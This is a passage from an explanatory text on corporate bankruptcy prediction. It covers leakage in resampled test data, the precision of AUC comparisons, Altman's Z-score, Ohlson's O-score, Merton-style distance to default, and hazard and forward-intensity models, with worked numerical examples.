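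Resampling is a common cause of leakage between training and test data. Researchers often add copies of failed firms, or use SMOTE to create artificial ones by interpolating between real failures. If they do this before splitting the data, copies or near-copies of the test firms end up in the training set. *Fallen Angel Bonds Investment and Bankruptcy Predictions* (2022) reports low scores on the original data and high scores after oversampling, and says the model is very likely overfitted because the rows of bankrupt firms were repeated.

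Readers often cannot tell from a published paper whether only the training data was resampled. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) covers 71 studies of resampling methods, of which 34 state that they resampled only the training data and 36 do not specify. The survey also describes more than 20 studies of preterm birth whose near-perfect scores collapsed when other researchers split the data before oversampling.

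Shahbazi, Şirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing corporate bankruptcy prediction and customer relationship sustainability*, report 99.99% accuracy and an AUC of 1.000 on the public Polish dataset with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They write that they oversampled only the training data, but they mention 16,525 test cases for one model. That is a fifth of their 82,628 records after oversampling, whereas a fifth of the 43,405 real records would be 8,681. This suggests that the test data included artificial firms created by oversampling.

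Oversampling cannot fully explain the near-perfect result, because the random forest also reached 99.93% when the researchers balanced the data by discarding surviving companies. They had merged five files with different forecast horizons, so some companies may appear in both the training and test data. Logistic regression, which is less able to memorise individual companies, had an AUC of only 0.73 after oversampling. A lender shown a result like this should look for a fault in the test before considering the model.

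*Assessing the Validity of k-Fold Cross-Validation for Model Selection* (2025) tested four kinds of oversampling on the public Taiwanese dataset, applying them only to the training data. All four gave worse results than no oversampling, both in cross-validation (training on all but one part of the data, testing on that part, and rotating) and on firms held back entirely. The comparison used only eight splits of one dataset, but it is a reason to doubt large gains that other studies attribute to oversampling.

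Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured several kinds of leakage by running each model with and without the mistake. The eight datasets did not include company failures, so the figures are only a guide to size:

| Mistake | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Replacing a category with its average outcome, calculated from all the data | 0.024 |
| Choosing inputs using all the data | 0.019 |
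| Copying a fifth of the test records into the training data | 0.015 |
| Rescaling inputs or filling gaps using all the data | about 0 |

A builder could leak test outcomes into the model by replacing each industry code with that industry's default rate, if the rate is calculated with the test firms included. This kind of leakage raised AUC by 0.059 when each category had only about two records, because each test record's own outcome made up much of its input. Having copies of the same records in the training and test data raised AUC by 0.026 for random forests but by less than 0.007 for logistic regression, so leakage can also make a flexible model look better than a simple one when it is not.

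Repeated use of the test set causes a similar bias. In *Bankruptcy Prediction via Hybrid Resampling and Stacking Ensemble Techniques*, Ampomah, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) combined 15 models with three resampling methods and ranked the models on the same test set used for the published results. If 45 models were equally good and chance moved each one's AUC independently by a standard deviation of 0.01, the best model's AUC would look about 0.022 too high. Builders should choose among candidates on separate validation data.

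### Comparing two models when few firms fail

The precision of a test depends mainly on the number of failures in it. When survivors vastly outnumber failures, the standard error of an AUC of A is roughly

√[(2A² ÷ (1 + A) − A²) ÷ number of failures]

*From Numbers to Words* (2024) describes a large set of US annual reports split by date, with 59 failures for validation and 122 for the final test. *The application of structural and machine learning models* uses a test set of Iranian listed companies with only nine. If a model scored an AUC of 0.85 on each, the uncertainty would be as follows:

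| Test data | Failures | Survivors | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian listed companies | 9 | 91 | 0.69 to 1.00 |
| US reports, validation | 59 | 12,265 | 0.79 to 0.91 |
| US reports, final test | 122 | 18,167 | 0.81 to 0.89 |

Two models tested on the same firms can be compared more precisely than these ranges suggest, because a firm that is hard for one model to rank correctly is often hard for the other. The DeLong test accounts for this. For each failing firm, it calculates the share of survivors that a model ranks as safer, counting ties as half. In the five-firm example these shares are 1 and 0.5, which average to the AUC of 0.75. The test then subtracts one model's share from the other's for each failing firm and uses the spread of the differences to test whether their average could be due to chance. It does the same for the survivors, which add little uncertainty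 when they are numerous.

Suppose a new model beats the old one by 0.02 and the differences among failing firms have a standard deviation of 0.10. With 50 failures, the standard error is 0.10 ÷ √50, or 0.014. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 16% of the time. With 200 failures, the standard error is 0.007 and the probability of such a gap falls to about 0.5%.

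Brunholm and colleagues used the DeLong test to compare the AUC of a logistic regression based on daily account data with that of two other models. The daily-data model beat an ordinary logistic regression by 0.0094, which was statistically significant, and XGBoost by 0.0056, which was not. They call the daily-data model and XGBoost "on par", but their figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.005 in XGBoost's favour to 0.016 in the daily-data model's favour. A non-significant result does not show that two models are equal, especially when there are few failures, so the test plan should state how large a difference would matter to the lender.

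The bootstrap is an alternative that also works for precision or profit. The analyst draws firms at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, then calculates the difference between the two models on that sample. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a range for the difference. The analyst should draw whole companies with all their yearly records, and whole groups where companies are connected, because treating related failures as independent makes the range too narrow. With only nine failures, even a careful bootstrap is unreliable, because the failures in every sample come from the same nine firms.

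The lender needs results from several years, because neither method can show from a single test year whether the better model would still be better under different economic conditions. If the two models were equally good and the years were independent, the new model would come out ahead in nine or more of ten yearly tests only about 1% of the time. In practice the years are not quite independent, because many of the same firms appear in each.

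## Scoring a company from its accounts

Many researchers compare new models with Altman's Z-score of 1968 or Ohlson's logit model of 1980, each of which combines a handful of accounting ratios into one number. In *A fifty year retrospective on credit risk models*, Altman still describes the Z-score as the standard against which most other models are measured.

### One ratio at a time

In 1932 FitzPatrick compared 13 ratios across pairs of failed and surviving firms. The failed firms usually had worse ratios, most clearly for profit relative to net worth (assets minus liabilities) and for net worth relative to debt. He compared the figures by eye and did not calculate an error rate.

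In 1966, Beaver tested 30 accounting ratios separately as predictors of failure, using 79 failed US firms and 79 survivors matched by industry and size. For each ratio, he found the cut-off that misclassified the fewest firms in one half of the sample, then applied it to the other half. The best ratio, cash flow to total debt, misclassified 13% of firms one year before failure and 22% five years before, whereas guessing would have misclassified half. Beaver's definition of failure was broad enough to include 16 firms that had only missed a dividend on preferred shares.

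Financial ratios can contradict each other. Altman (2000) points out in *Predicting Financial Distress of Companies* that a firm with poor profits may look safe because it holds plenty of liquid assets. An analyst then needs a rule for how much weight to give each ratio.

### How Altman found the weights

Altman (1968), in *Financial ratios, discriminant analysis and the prediction of corporate bankruptcy*, derived that rule from data. He paired 33 US manufacturers that filed for bankruptcy between 1946 and 1965 with 33 surviving manufacturers of similar size and industry, using accounts from the same years. He started with 22 candidate ratios and kept the five that together best predicted bankruptcy.

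Discriminant analysis chooses weights that push the two groups' average scores as far apart as possible, relative to the spread of scores within each group. It also takes account of how the ratios move together. Suppose failing firms trail survivors by 1 standard deviation on profitability and by only 0.2 on turnover (sales relative to assets). If the two ratios are unrelated, turnover gets a fifth of the weight of profitability. If they have a correlation of −0.5 within each group, the weights are

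profitability: (1 + 0.5 × 0.2) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.47

turnover: (0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.93

Turnover now gets almost two-thirds as much weight as profitability, because sound firms with thin profits often make up for them with high sales. Similarly, in Altman's sample, turnover barely differed between bankrupt and non-bankrupt firms, yet it made the second-largest contribution to separating them.

The table shows the weights, the group averages and the calculation for the example firm. Working capital is current assets minus current liabilities.

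| Ratio | Weight | Average, failed firms | Average, survivors | Example firm | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working capital ÷ total assets | 1.2 | −0.06 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Retained earnings ÷ total assets | 1.4 | −0.63 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Operating profit ÷ total assets | 3.3 | −0.32 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.198 |
| Market value of shares ÷ total liabilities | 0.6 | 0.40 | 2.48 | 0.571 | 0.343 |
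| Sales ÷ total assets | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Z-score | | −0.29 | 5.02 | | 1.97 |

Every firm in the original sample with a score below 1.81 had failed, and every firm above 2.99 had survived. The example firm's score of 1.97 is in the zone of uncertainty between those two values. A cut-off of 2.675 gave the fewest errors in the sample and would class the firm as a likely bankruptcy. The firm would pass at 1.81, the cut-off that Altman later recommended as more realistic.

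The 1968 paper used weights of 0.012, 0.014, 0.033 and 0.006 for the first four ratios, which the user had to enter as percentages (10, not 0.10). Entering them as decimals gives the example firm a score of 1.11, almost all of it from the sales ratio, and wrongly puts the firm in the distress zone.

### Accuracy one and two years ahead

With a cut-off of about 2.67, the Z-score classified 95% of the original 66 firms correctly from their last accounts before bankruptcy. Using accounts from one year earlier, the figure fell to 83%. Altman also tested the score on failed firms that he had not used to find the weights:

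| Failed firms | Number | Caught from last accounts | Caught from accounts a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 33 | 94% | 72% |
| Second sample | 25 | 96% | 80% |
| 1969–1975 | 86 | 82% | 68% |
| 1976–1995 | 110 | 85% | 75% |
| 1997–1999 | 120 | 94% | 74% |

The score was of little use three or more years before bankruptcy, identifying 48% of the original failures at three years and 29% at four. Even "one year ahead" overstates the warning, because the last accounts preceded bankruptcy by only seven and a half months on average. A lender that received them four months after year-end would have had about three and a half months' warning.

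The table covers only companies that failed, and the score was worse at avoiding false alarms. Of 66 manufacturers that had made losses but survived, it classed 14 as bankrupt. A cut-off of 1.81 caught 84% of the 1997–1999 failures, but by 1999 more than 20% of US industrial firms scored below it. If 1% of firms fail, only about 4% of those below the cut-off would be among them.

### Versions for unlisted and non-manufacturing firms

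An unlisted firm has no share price. Altman advises against simply putting the book value of equity into the old formula, and he re-estimated all the weights instead. In the resulting Z′-score, the fourth ratio is book equity ÷ total liabilities:

Z′ = 0.717X₁ + 0.847X₂ + 3.107X₃ + 0.420X₄ + 0.998X₅

The Z″-score, for firms outside manufacturing, also drops turnover, which varies widely between industries:

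Z″ = 6.56X₁ + 3.26X₂ + 6.72X₃ + 1.05X₄

The example firm has book equity of 30 million, so X₄ is 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43. Its Z′ of 1.66 and Z″ of 2.00 both fall in the zone of uncertainty, which runs from 1.23 to 2.90 for Z′ and from 1.10 to 2.60 for Z″.

For emerging markets, Altman added 3.25 to Z″ so that a score of zero corresponds to a bond in default. The example firm's adjusted score of 5.25 equals the 1994 average for US companies rated BB+, one step below investment grade. Adding the constant without also raising the cut-offs by 3.25 would make almost every firm look safe.

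### Ohlson's logit model

Ohlson (1980), in *Financial Ratios and the Probabilistic Prediction of Bankruptcy*, replaced discriminant analysis with logistic regression, also called logit. Discriminant analysis assumes that the ratios are normally distributed in each group, with the same variances and correlations in both. Skogsvik notes that financial ratios typically violate these assumptions, and that discriminant analysis does not directly produce a probability. Logistic regression needs neither assumption and gives a probability for each firm.

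Ohlson used 105 US industrial companies that went bankrupt between 1970 and 1976, and 2,058 that did not. He chose not to pair each bankrupt company with a similar one that had survived, because the matching criteria are somewhat arbitrary and because matching companies on size makes it impossible to measure the effect of size. He included size as a variable instead, and it was one of the strongest predictors. He also checked when companies had released their accounts, since some earlier researchers had used accounts published after the bankruptcies they were trying to predict.

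His one-year model starts from −1.32 and adds nine weighted variables:

| Variable | Weight |
|---|---|
| Size: natural logarithm of (total assets in dollars ÷ a price index) | −0.407 |
| Total liabilities ÷ total assets | 6.03 |
| Working capital ÷ total assets | −1.43 |
| Current liabilities ÷ current assets | 0.0757 |
| 1 if liabilities exceed assets, otherwise 0 | −1.72 |
| Net income ÷ total assets | −2.37 |
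| Funds from operations ÷ total liabilities | −1.83 |
| 1 if the firm made a net loss in each of the last two years, otherwise 0 | 0.285 |
| Change in net income, on a scale from −1 to 1 | −0.521 |

A higher O-score means more risk, the opposite of the Z-score. The formula for the probability is

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

For a score of −3, this gives a probability of failure of 1 ÷ (1 + 20.1), or 4.7%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of failure by 2.72. If liabilities rise by 10% of assets and nothing else changes, the score rises by 0.603, which multiplies the odds by 1.83 and raises the probability from 4.7% to 8.3%.

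The algorithm finds the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. If the model gives a firm a 20% chance of failure, the probability of the firm's recorded outcome is 0.20 if it failed and 0.80 if it survived. The algorithm multiplies these probabilities across all firms and adjusts the weights until the product stops growing.

Ohlson's probabilities still need correcting before a lender can use them. Failures made up 4.9% of his sample because he collected seven years of failures but used only one annual report for each surviving firm. If 1% of firms in a population fail each year, his model's odds of failure are about five times too high, and the 4.7% probability should be about 1%.

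At a cut-off of 3.8%, the model missed 12.4% of the failures and flagged 17.4% of the survivors. Ohlson chose that cut-off to minimise the sum of the two error rates on the same firms he used to fit the model, so the rates are somewhat lower than they would be on other firms.

### The scores on recent data

In her 2025–26 master's thesis, *Validity of traditional bankruptcy prediction models during crisis periods*, Oberhößel tested the scores on US listed companies from 1998 to 2022. The test set had 148 failures and 2,960 survivors. She also re-estimated the weights on other companies from the same years. The average error below is the mean of the error rates for failures and survivors, so a coin toss would have an average error of 50%.

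| Model and cut-off | Failures missed | Survivors flagged | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-score, original weights, 2.675 | 23.0% | 52.0% | 37.5% |
| Z-score, original weights, 1.81 | 31.1% | 39.7% | 35.4% |
| Z-score, new weights | 29.1% | 57.1% | 43.1% |
| Z″-score, new weights | 34.5% | 35.9% | 35.2% |
| O-score, original weights, 0.6 | 29.7% | 39.4% | 34.6% |
| O-score, new weights | 26.4% | 34.4% | 30.4% |

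The original Z-score still catches about the same share of failures as it used to, but it raises far more false alarms. Oberhößel scored each failing firm on its second-to-last available accounts, so her results are comparable with Altman's tests on accounts from a year before the last set. Altman's tests caught 68% to 80% of failures, and Oberhößel's caught 77% at the same cut-off. False alarms rose from 6% of surviving firms in Altman's original sample to 52% in Oberhößel's.

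Healthy companies now often have accounts that would once have signalled trouble. In Ohlson's sample, 4% of the companies that survived had made losses two years running, compared with 39% in the modern sample. Many listed technology companies spend heavily on growth before they make a profit. Oberhößel gives the example of Amazon, whose accumulated losses exceeded its accumulated profits for its first eleven years on the stock market.

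New weights reduced the O-score's average error by about 4 percentage points, less than Oberhößel's thesis suggests. The gain appears to be 13 points at Ohlson's own cut-off of 3.8%, where the original weights had an average error of 43.5%. But Oberhößel entered assets in millions of dollars and left out the price index, which raises every original score by about 3 and multiplies the predicted odds of failure by about 20, so nearly every firm looks risky. The 4-point estimate uses a cut-off of 0.6, which roughly offsets this mistake. With only 148 failures, chance alone could move each average error by 3 or 4 points. The new weights were also estimated from the same years as the test, whereas a lender has to use weights from earlier years.

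New weights made the Z-score's results worse. The weight on retained earnings turned slightly negative, and when Oberhößel fitted the same five ratios by logistic regression, none was statistically significant. *Bankruptcy Prediction and Corporate Governance* (2020), another master's thesis, reports however that re-estimating Altman's weights improved prediction after the 2008 financial crisis. That study had only 30 bankrupt and 30 surviving firms, so catching or missing one bankrupt firm changes the share caught by more than 3 percentage points. Oberhößel's result deserves more confidence, though extreme ratios in her data may have hurt discriminant analysis in particular.

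When she re-estimated the O-score, the weight on liabilities fell from 6.03 to 0.21, while the weight on two years of losses rose from 0.285 to 1.68. Recessions did little to reduce the accuracy of the re-estimated models, but accuracy varied by industry. The lowest average error, 25.8%, was for makers of computers, software and electronic equipment.

An earlier study by Beaver, McNichols and Rhie, however, found no significant decline over time in how well accounting ratios predict bankruptcy, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why You Shouldn't Discount Financial Statements* (2005). The two findings are compatible, since ratios can stay informative while the best weights and cut-offs for them change.

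### Reasons to keep the scores, and to distrust them

An analyst can calculate a Z-score by hand from five ratios and see how much each one contributes. Braunsberger and Aschauer (2025), in *Corporate Failure Prediction*, conclude that the method's simplicity and low cost suit firms with few analytical resources. They cite GTI Corporation, whose managers used the formula during a financial crisis to find which figures they most needed to improve. Because the weights are fixed, a company's score can change only if its own figures do, which makes scores comparable over time.

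But those figures can change without any change in the business. Since 2019, international accounting rules have required companies to put most leases on the balance sheet. Suppose this adds 20 million to the example firm's assets and liabilities, with 4 million of the liabilities due within a year. If profit and share price stay the same, the Z-score falls from 1.97 to 1.58, which moves the firm from the zone of uncertainty into the distress zone.

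Differences between industries can have as large an effect. More than half of the example firm's score comes from sales. A firm with otherwise the same finances, but in an industry where sales are typically half of total assets, would score 1.37. The Z″-score leaves out sales to avoid this problem, but it still applies the same weights to a software company and a steelmaker.

Both models are also linear in their ratios, so one very good figure can cancel out any number of bad ones. If a company's shares are worth 20 times its liabilities, that ratio adds 12 points to its Z-score, and the company could have an operating loss as large as its total assets and still look safe. During the share boom of the late 1990s, the average Z-score of US industrial firms rose from between 4 and 5 to almost 10, mostly because share prices rose, while the median hardly moved.

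Small companies are a further difficulty because both scores were developed using data from listed firms. *Corporate Bankruptcy Prediction* (Ramalho, Madaleno and Mota, 2025), a review of 541 papers, finds that models designed for large companies are inadequate for small ones, whose accounts can be volatile and easy to manipulate. Research on small firms still mostly uses logistic regression and discriminant analysis, but with weights fitted to those firms.

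A bank can do the same with its own borrowers, which gives a fairer baseline than either published formula. If a new machine-learning model beats only the 1968 weights, the improvement may come from newer data instead of a better method. To tell which, the builder should fit a logistic regression to the same training data and choose both models' cut-offs on the same validation data.

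## Adding share prices and the passage of time

A company's accounts are months old by the time a lender sees them, but if its shares trade on an exchange, their price changes every day. That price reflects what investors expect, so it can fall long before the next accounts show trouble. In the 1970s the economist Robert Merton worked out how to estimate a company's probability of default from its share price. Later models follow each firm from year to year and use both prices and accounts.

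### Shares as an option on the firm's assets

*On the pricing of corporate debt* (Merton, 1973; journal version 1974) treats a company's shares as a call option on its assets. A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price on a later date. Suppose all 70 million of the example firm's liabilities fall due in one year. If its assets are then worth 100 million, the shareholders repay the lenders and keep 30 million. If the assets are worth only 60 million, the shareholders let the firm default and the lenders take the assets, because limited liability means the shareholders don't have to cover the shortfall. The shareholders in effect hold an option to buy the assets for 70 million, and default means they have chosen not to use it.

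The chance of default therefore depends on the market value of the assets and on how much that value moves in a year (its volatility). Nobody can observe either figure directly, but option theory links them to the value and volatility of the shares:

E = V × N(d₁) − F × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

σE = (V ÷ E) × N(d₁) × σV

d₁ = [ln(V ÷ F) + (r + ½σV²) × T] ÷ (σV√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σV√T

E is the market value of the shares and σE their volatility, V is the asset value and σV its volatility, F is the debt, T is the number of years until it falls due, and r is the risk-free interest rate. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The second equation accounts for the way debt makes shares more volatile than assets. If the example firm's assets fell by 10%, from 110 million to 99 million, the shareholders would bear nearly all of the loss and their shares would fall by about 27%.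 Share volatility of 50% therefore implies asset volatility of about 18%.

An analyst solves the two equations for V and σV, then calculates the distance to default, which measures how far the assets are above the debt in standard deviations:

distance to default = [ln(V ÷ F) + (μ − ½σV²) × T] ÷ (σV√T)

Here μ is the expected return on the assets. With μ and r both set to zero, the example firm has a distance to default of 2.4. About 0.9% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.4 standard deviations below the mean, and this is the PD that Merton's model implies.

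### A shortcut that needs no equation-solving

Bharath and Shumway (2006), in *Forecasting Default with the Merton Model*, replace the two equations with rough guesses that anyone can calculate. They take the asset value as shares plus debt, and assume that the debt has a volatility of 5% plus a quarter of the share volatility. For the example firm, treating all liabilities as debt and the expected return as zero:

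asset value = 40 + 70 = 110

asset volatility = (40 ÷ 110) × 0.50 + (70 ÷ 110) × (0.05 + 0.25 × 0.50) ≈ 0.29

distance to default = [ln(110 ÷ 70) − ½ × 0.29²] ÷ 0.29 ≈ 1.4

implied PD = N(−1.4) ≈ 8%

This PD is about nine times the one from the full equations, almost entirely because the shortcut uses a higher asset volatility. Yet the two versions rank firms about equally well. Bharath and Shumway compared them on US listed firms from 1980 to 2003, a sample with 1,449 defaults. The riskiest tenth of firms contained 64.9% of the defaults when ranked by the full model and 65.8% when ranked by the shortcut.

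Other choices change the PD just as much. Bharath and Shumway use the past year's share return as the expected return, so if the example firm's shares had fallen by 30% over the past year to their present value, its PD would be over 35%. They also count only short-term debt and half of long-term debt, since long-term lenders cannot demand repayment this year. Counting the example firm's current liabilities and half of its other liabilities gives a debt of 50 million and a PD of 4.6%.

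### Replacing the normal curve with observed defaults

A bank that breaks even at a PD of 3.2% would lend to the example firm if its PD were estimated at 0.9% and refuse if it were estimated at 8%, though both estimates come from the same share price and debt. Reisz and Perlich, in *A Market Based Approach to Bankruptcy Prediction*, call the PDs from such models miscalibrated.

Part of the trouble is the assumed curve, which matters most for safe firms. In *Portfolio Management of Default Risk*, Kealhofer and Bohn (1993) explain the model used by KMV, a company that sold default estimates to banks. Their example is a firm with debt of 75 million and assets of 150 million, with a standard deviation of 25 million a year. The firm defaults if its assets fall by three standard deviations, and they put the probability of this at 0.3%. A normal curve gives 0.13%, while the lognormal curve that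 they say they assume, and that Merton also used, gives about 0.003%. They warn that a lender has to measure the shape of the curve from actual default rates.

KMV did this by grouping past firms by distance to default and counting how many in each group defaulted within a year. Suppose a lender's records contain 4,000 cases in which a listed firm began the year with a distance to default near 1.4, and 120 of those firms defaulted within the year. The lender would then give the example firm a PD of 3%, just low enough to approve the loan. The records must use the same version of the formula as the new calculation, because the same firm gets 1.4 with the shortcut and 2.4 with the full equations.

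By 2006, when the rating agency Moody's owned KMV, the mapping was based on 30 years of history and the company's database held more than 7,600 defaults, according to *Structural Modeling in Practice* (Bohn, 2006), a presentation by the company's head of research. KMV had also relaxed several of Merton's assumptions. In its model, a firm could default at any time instead of only when its debt fell due, interest and dividend payments reduced the firm's assets, and the default point, the asset value at which firms default, was estimated from data.

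### Following each firm from year to year

Merton's model needs a history of defaults only to map its output to probabilities. Statistical models need one from the start, and the early ones, including Altman's and Ohlson's, generally used a single set of accounts from each firm. Shumway (2001), in *Forecasting Bankruptcy More Accurately*, argues that these static models give biased probabilities. The builder has to choose which year's accounts to use and, for firms that failed, usually takes the last set before bankruptcy. This discards the earlier years in which those firms looked weak but survived.

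Suppose 50 firms fail, each after four years of weak accounts, and the surviving firms have 190 weak years between them. Of the 390 weak years in total, 50 are followed by failure within a year, a rate of 13%. If the model's builder keeps only the last accounts of each failed firm, 150 of the weak years are lost and the rate becomes 50 in 240, or 21%. Correcting for the proportion of failed firms in the sample would not fix this, because the missing records are all from weak years.

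Shumway's remedy is a hazard model. The hazard is the chance that a firm fails this year, given that it has survived until now. The model turns a weighted score into a hazard with the same formula as Ohlson's, but recalculates the score every year from the firm's latest figures. The algorithm maximises the likelihood, which is a product with one factor for each year of each firm's data. The factor is (1 − hazard) if the firm survives that year and the hazard if it fails. If a firm has hazards of 1%, 2% and 5% in three successive years and fails in the third, it contributes 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.05, or about 0.0485.

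This hazard model is the same calculation as a logistic regression with one record per firm per year, so a builder can run it in ordinary software. Unless the builder corrects for it, the software will treat ten records from one firm as ten independent firms and overstate how certain the weights are. In the 1999 working version of the paper, Shumway adds that a static model counts a firm that merged as healthy, whereas a hazard model uses the firm's records only up to the merger. A hazard model can also include the state of the economy, which is the same for every firm in a year but differs between years.

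When Shumway re-estimated earlier models in this way, about half of their accounting ratios no longer had a statistically significant link to bankruptcy. Three market measures were strongly linked to it: the total value of the firm's shares, their past return, and the part of their volatility that general market movements do not explain. His model combining these with accounting ratios predicted later bankruptcies better than the alternatives he tested.

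### What prices add to accounts

Share prices react faster than accounting scores. If the market value of the example firm's shares halved to 20 million and their volatility rose to 80%, its Z-score would fall from 1.97 to 1.80, while the PD from the shortcut would rise from 8% to 31%.

Campbell, Hilscher and Szilagyi (*In Search of Distress Risk*, 2008) ran one of the largest tests, using 1.7 million monthly records of US listed firms from 1963 to 2003. The records contain 1,614 failures, defined as a bankruptcy filing, a default rating or removal from the stock exchange for financial reasons. They started with five measures Shumway had used, then measured assets at market value, gave recent months more weight, and added cash holdings, the market-to-book ratio and share price.

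In the month before failure, firms had average liabilities of 73% of the market value of their assets and average share volatility of 117% a year. The averages for all firms were 45% and 56%. The example firm's liabilities, at 64%, are closer to the average for failing firms, but its volatility, at 50%, is below the average for all firms, which is a reason to weigh the two separately. For an otherwise average firm in the fitted model, an increase of one standard deviation in liabilities raised the chance of failure by 156%. The same increase in volatility raised it by 64%, and the same increase in profitability cut it by 44%.

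The table compares this model with distance to default. Pseudo-R² measures how much better a model fits the outcomes than one that gives every firm the same probability. A perfect model would score 1.

| Forecast | Distance to default alone | Campbell and colleagues' model | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure in the next month | 0.159 | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| Failure a year later | 0.066 | 0.114 | 0.117 |
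| Failure three years later | 0.026 | 0.044 | 0.045 |

Distance to default is calculated mainly from liabilities and volatility, and it adds almost nothing to a model that already contains both. The results were nearly as good when each forecast used only data from earlier years. But they are strongest for the next month, when a lender can do little. Over longer horizons, the weight on liabilities shrinks to about a fifth of its one-month value, while the weight on volatility hardly changes.

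Bharath and Shumway reach a similar conclusion by ranking firms. In their tests on data from 1991 to 2003, the tenth of firms that Merton's model ranked riskiest contained 68.8% of defaults. A hazard model that added share returns, share volatility, profitability and the amounts of equity and debt raised this share to 77.1%. Removing Merton's PD from the hazard model reduced it only to 76.8%. The published paper, *Forecasting Default with the Merton Distance to Default Model* (2008), concludes that the form of Merton's formula is useful but that its PD leaves out relevant information.

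Bohn objects that this test assumes a particular shape for the link between the PD and default, and could therefore wrongly reject a good measure. That may affect the significance tests, but it cannot explain the gap in ranking, because changing the shape of the curve does not change the order of the firms. His better point is that the shortcut is less accurate than KMV's commercial product. In KMV's own tests on US firms from 1996 to 2006, the shortcut had an AUC of 0.87 and the full commercial model 0.91, with most of the gain coming from KMV's more realistic option formula. Bharath and Shumway could not check this because they found KMV's data too expensive. For the 80 firms whose KMV estimates had been published in a magazine, the shortcut's rankings had a correlation of 0.79 with KMV's.

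Combining both kinds of data also helps outside the United States. Charalambakis, Espenlaub and Garrett, in *On The Prediction Of Financial Distress For UK firms*, found that a hazard model with accounting and market data gave more accurate predictions for British companies.

### Predicting several years ahead

A five-year loan needs more than a one-year PD, but next year's inputs are unknown. Forecasting two inputs for each of 12,000 firms would mean forecasting about 24,000 linked quantities. *Multiperiod Corporate Default Prediction* (Duan, Sun and Wang, 2010) avoids this with a forward-intensity model, which has two sets of weights for each future month up to three years ahead, both applied to today's data. One set gives the rate of default in that month, and the other gives the rate at which firms leave the data for other reasons, such as a merger.

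The model then adds up the monthly chances of default, multiplying each by the chance that the firm is still there at the start of that month. To illustrate with years instead of months, suppose a firm has a 2% chance of defaulting and an 8% chance of merging in the first year, and a 3% chance of defaulting in the second year if it remains. Its two-year PD is 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.03, or 4.7%. Other exits matter because they are more common than default. Each year, between 5.1% and 13.7% of the firms in the sample left for other reasons, while 0.3% to 3.2% defaulted.

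The sample covers 12,225 US listed firms, including banks, from 1991 to 2010. The version that Duan and colleagues published in 2012 extends it to 2011. In the earlier version, the AUC was above 0.95 for defaults within three months, above 0.90 for one year, 0.87 for two years and 0.83 for three. Forecasts made month by month from 2001, using only data available at the time, ranked firms about as well. The predicted number of defaults was less reliable, especially around the dot-com crash and the 2008–09 financial crisis. The method also does not account for correlated defaults more than one month ahead. Duan and Fulop (2012) try to correct this in *Multiperiod Corporate Default Prediction with the Partially-Conditioned Forward Intensity*.

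Duan and colleagues applied the model to Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that filed for bankruptcy in September 2008:

| Date of forecast | Distance to default | PD, one year | PD, three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 2.7 | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| September 2006 | 1.2 | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| September 2007 | 0.1 | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| June 2008 | −1.7 | 6.6% | 12.4% |

The predicted month of highest default risk also moved closer, from about 24 months away in 2006 to six months away in June 2008. A lender with a cut-off of 3.2% would still have approved a one-year loan to Lehman in September 2007, and Lehman failed in the month that loan would have been due. A single famous failure also doesn't show how many firms with similar forecasts survived.

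### Borrowers without shares, and prices that mislead

Most borrowers have no traded shares. In 2001 KMV's model for listed firms covered nearly 30,000 companies worldwide, while Germany alone has about 3.5 million businesses. KMV sold a separate model for unlisted firms. A bank can also fit a hazard model to accounts and payment records alone, perhaps adding the share returns of listed firms in the borrower's industry. Newly listed companies are also hard to assess, because their shares tend to be unusually volatile at first. KMV therefore blended each firm's measured volatility with a typical figure for its size, industry and country.

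Share prices can also be wrong. Duan and colleagues found that firms with the same distance to default and other figures were more likely to default after the stock market had risen. They suggest that a stock market boom makes firms look healthier than they are. CFO, a magazine for finance directors, raised a similar concern after the dot-com crash, when KMV's measures improved along with share prices, even though the typical company's long-term debt had grown by almost half.

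Investors may be particularly slow to recognise distress. From 1981 to 2003, the 1% of shares that Campbell and colleagues' model rated most likely to fail returned about 16 percentage points a year less than the market. If investors had priced the risk correctly, those shares should have earned more than safe ones. This suggests that a distance to default based on those prices would have understated the risk of default, although the pattern appears to have weakened since.

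Loan prices can also react late. First Brands, a US car-parts maker, filed for bankruptcy in September 2025, and its loans lost most of their value only in the weeks around the filing. Moody's reports that its model, which also uses accounts and records of late payment to suppliers, had shown a sharply rising PD since early 2024. Moody's sells that model and chose the case after the bankruptcy, so the example is better evidence of the market's delay than of the model's accuracy.

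A share price may also reflect what lenders have already done. If a bank cuts the example firm's credit line and the news gets out, the shares fall. A model trained on such cases would treat the fall as an early warning, when the bank's decision had both caused it and made default more likely. The bank might then see the higher PD as confirmation and cut the line again. According to CFO, about 80 of the world's 100 largest banks were KMV clients and almost all of them used its estimates in loan decisions, so one fall in a share price could have led many lenders to reduce lending at the same time. Rescues, by contrast, make default less likely. Duan and colleagues found that after the US government began supporting companies in September 2008, there were fewer defaults than prices and accounts implied.

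The forward-intensity model assumes that one firm's default does not affect the inputs for others, and it has no input for lenders' decisions. A bank can at least examine the effect of its own decisions by recording the date of every change to a credit limit. It can then test the model using share prices from before each change and see how much of the model's warning of default remains.

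## Training machine-learning models on company data

In a logistic regression, a given rise in debt multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor for every firm. But high debt may raise the risk of failure only slightly for a firm with steady profits and much more for one that is losing money. The builder of a logistic regression has to think of such combinations and add them by hand, whereas machine-learning models can find them in the data.

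### From neural networks to boosted trees

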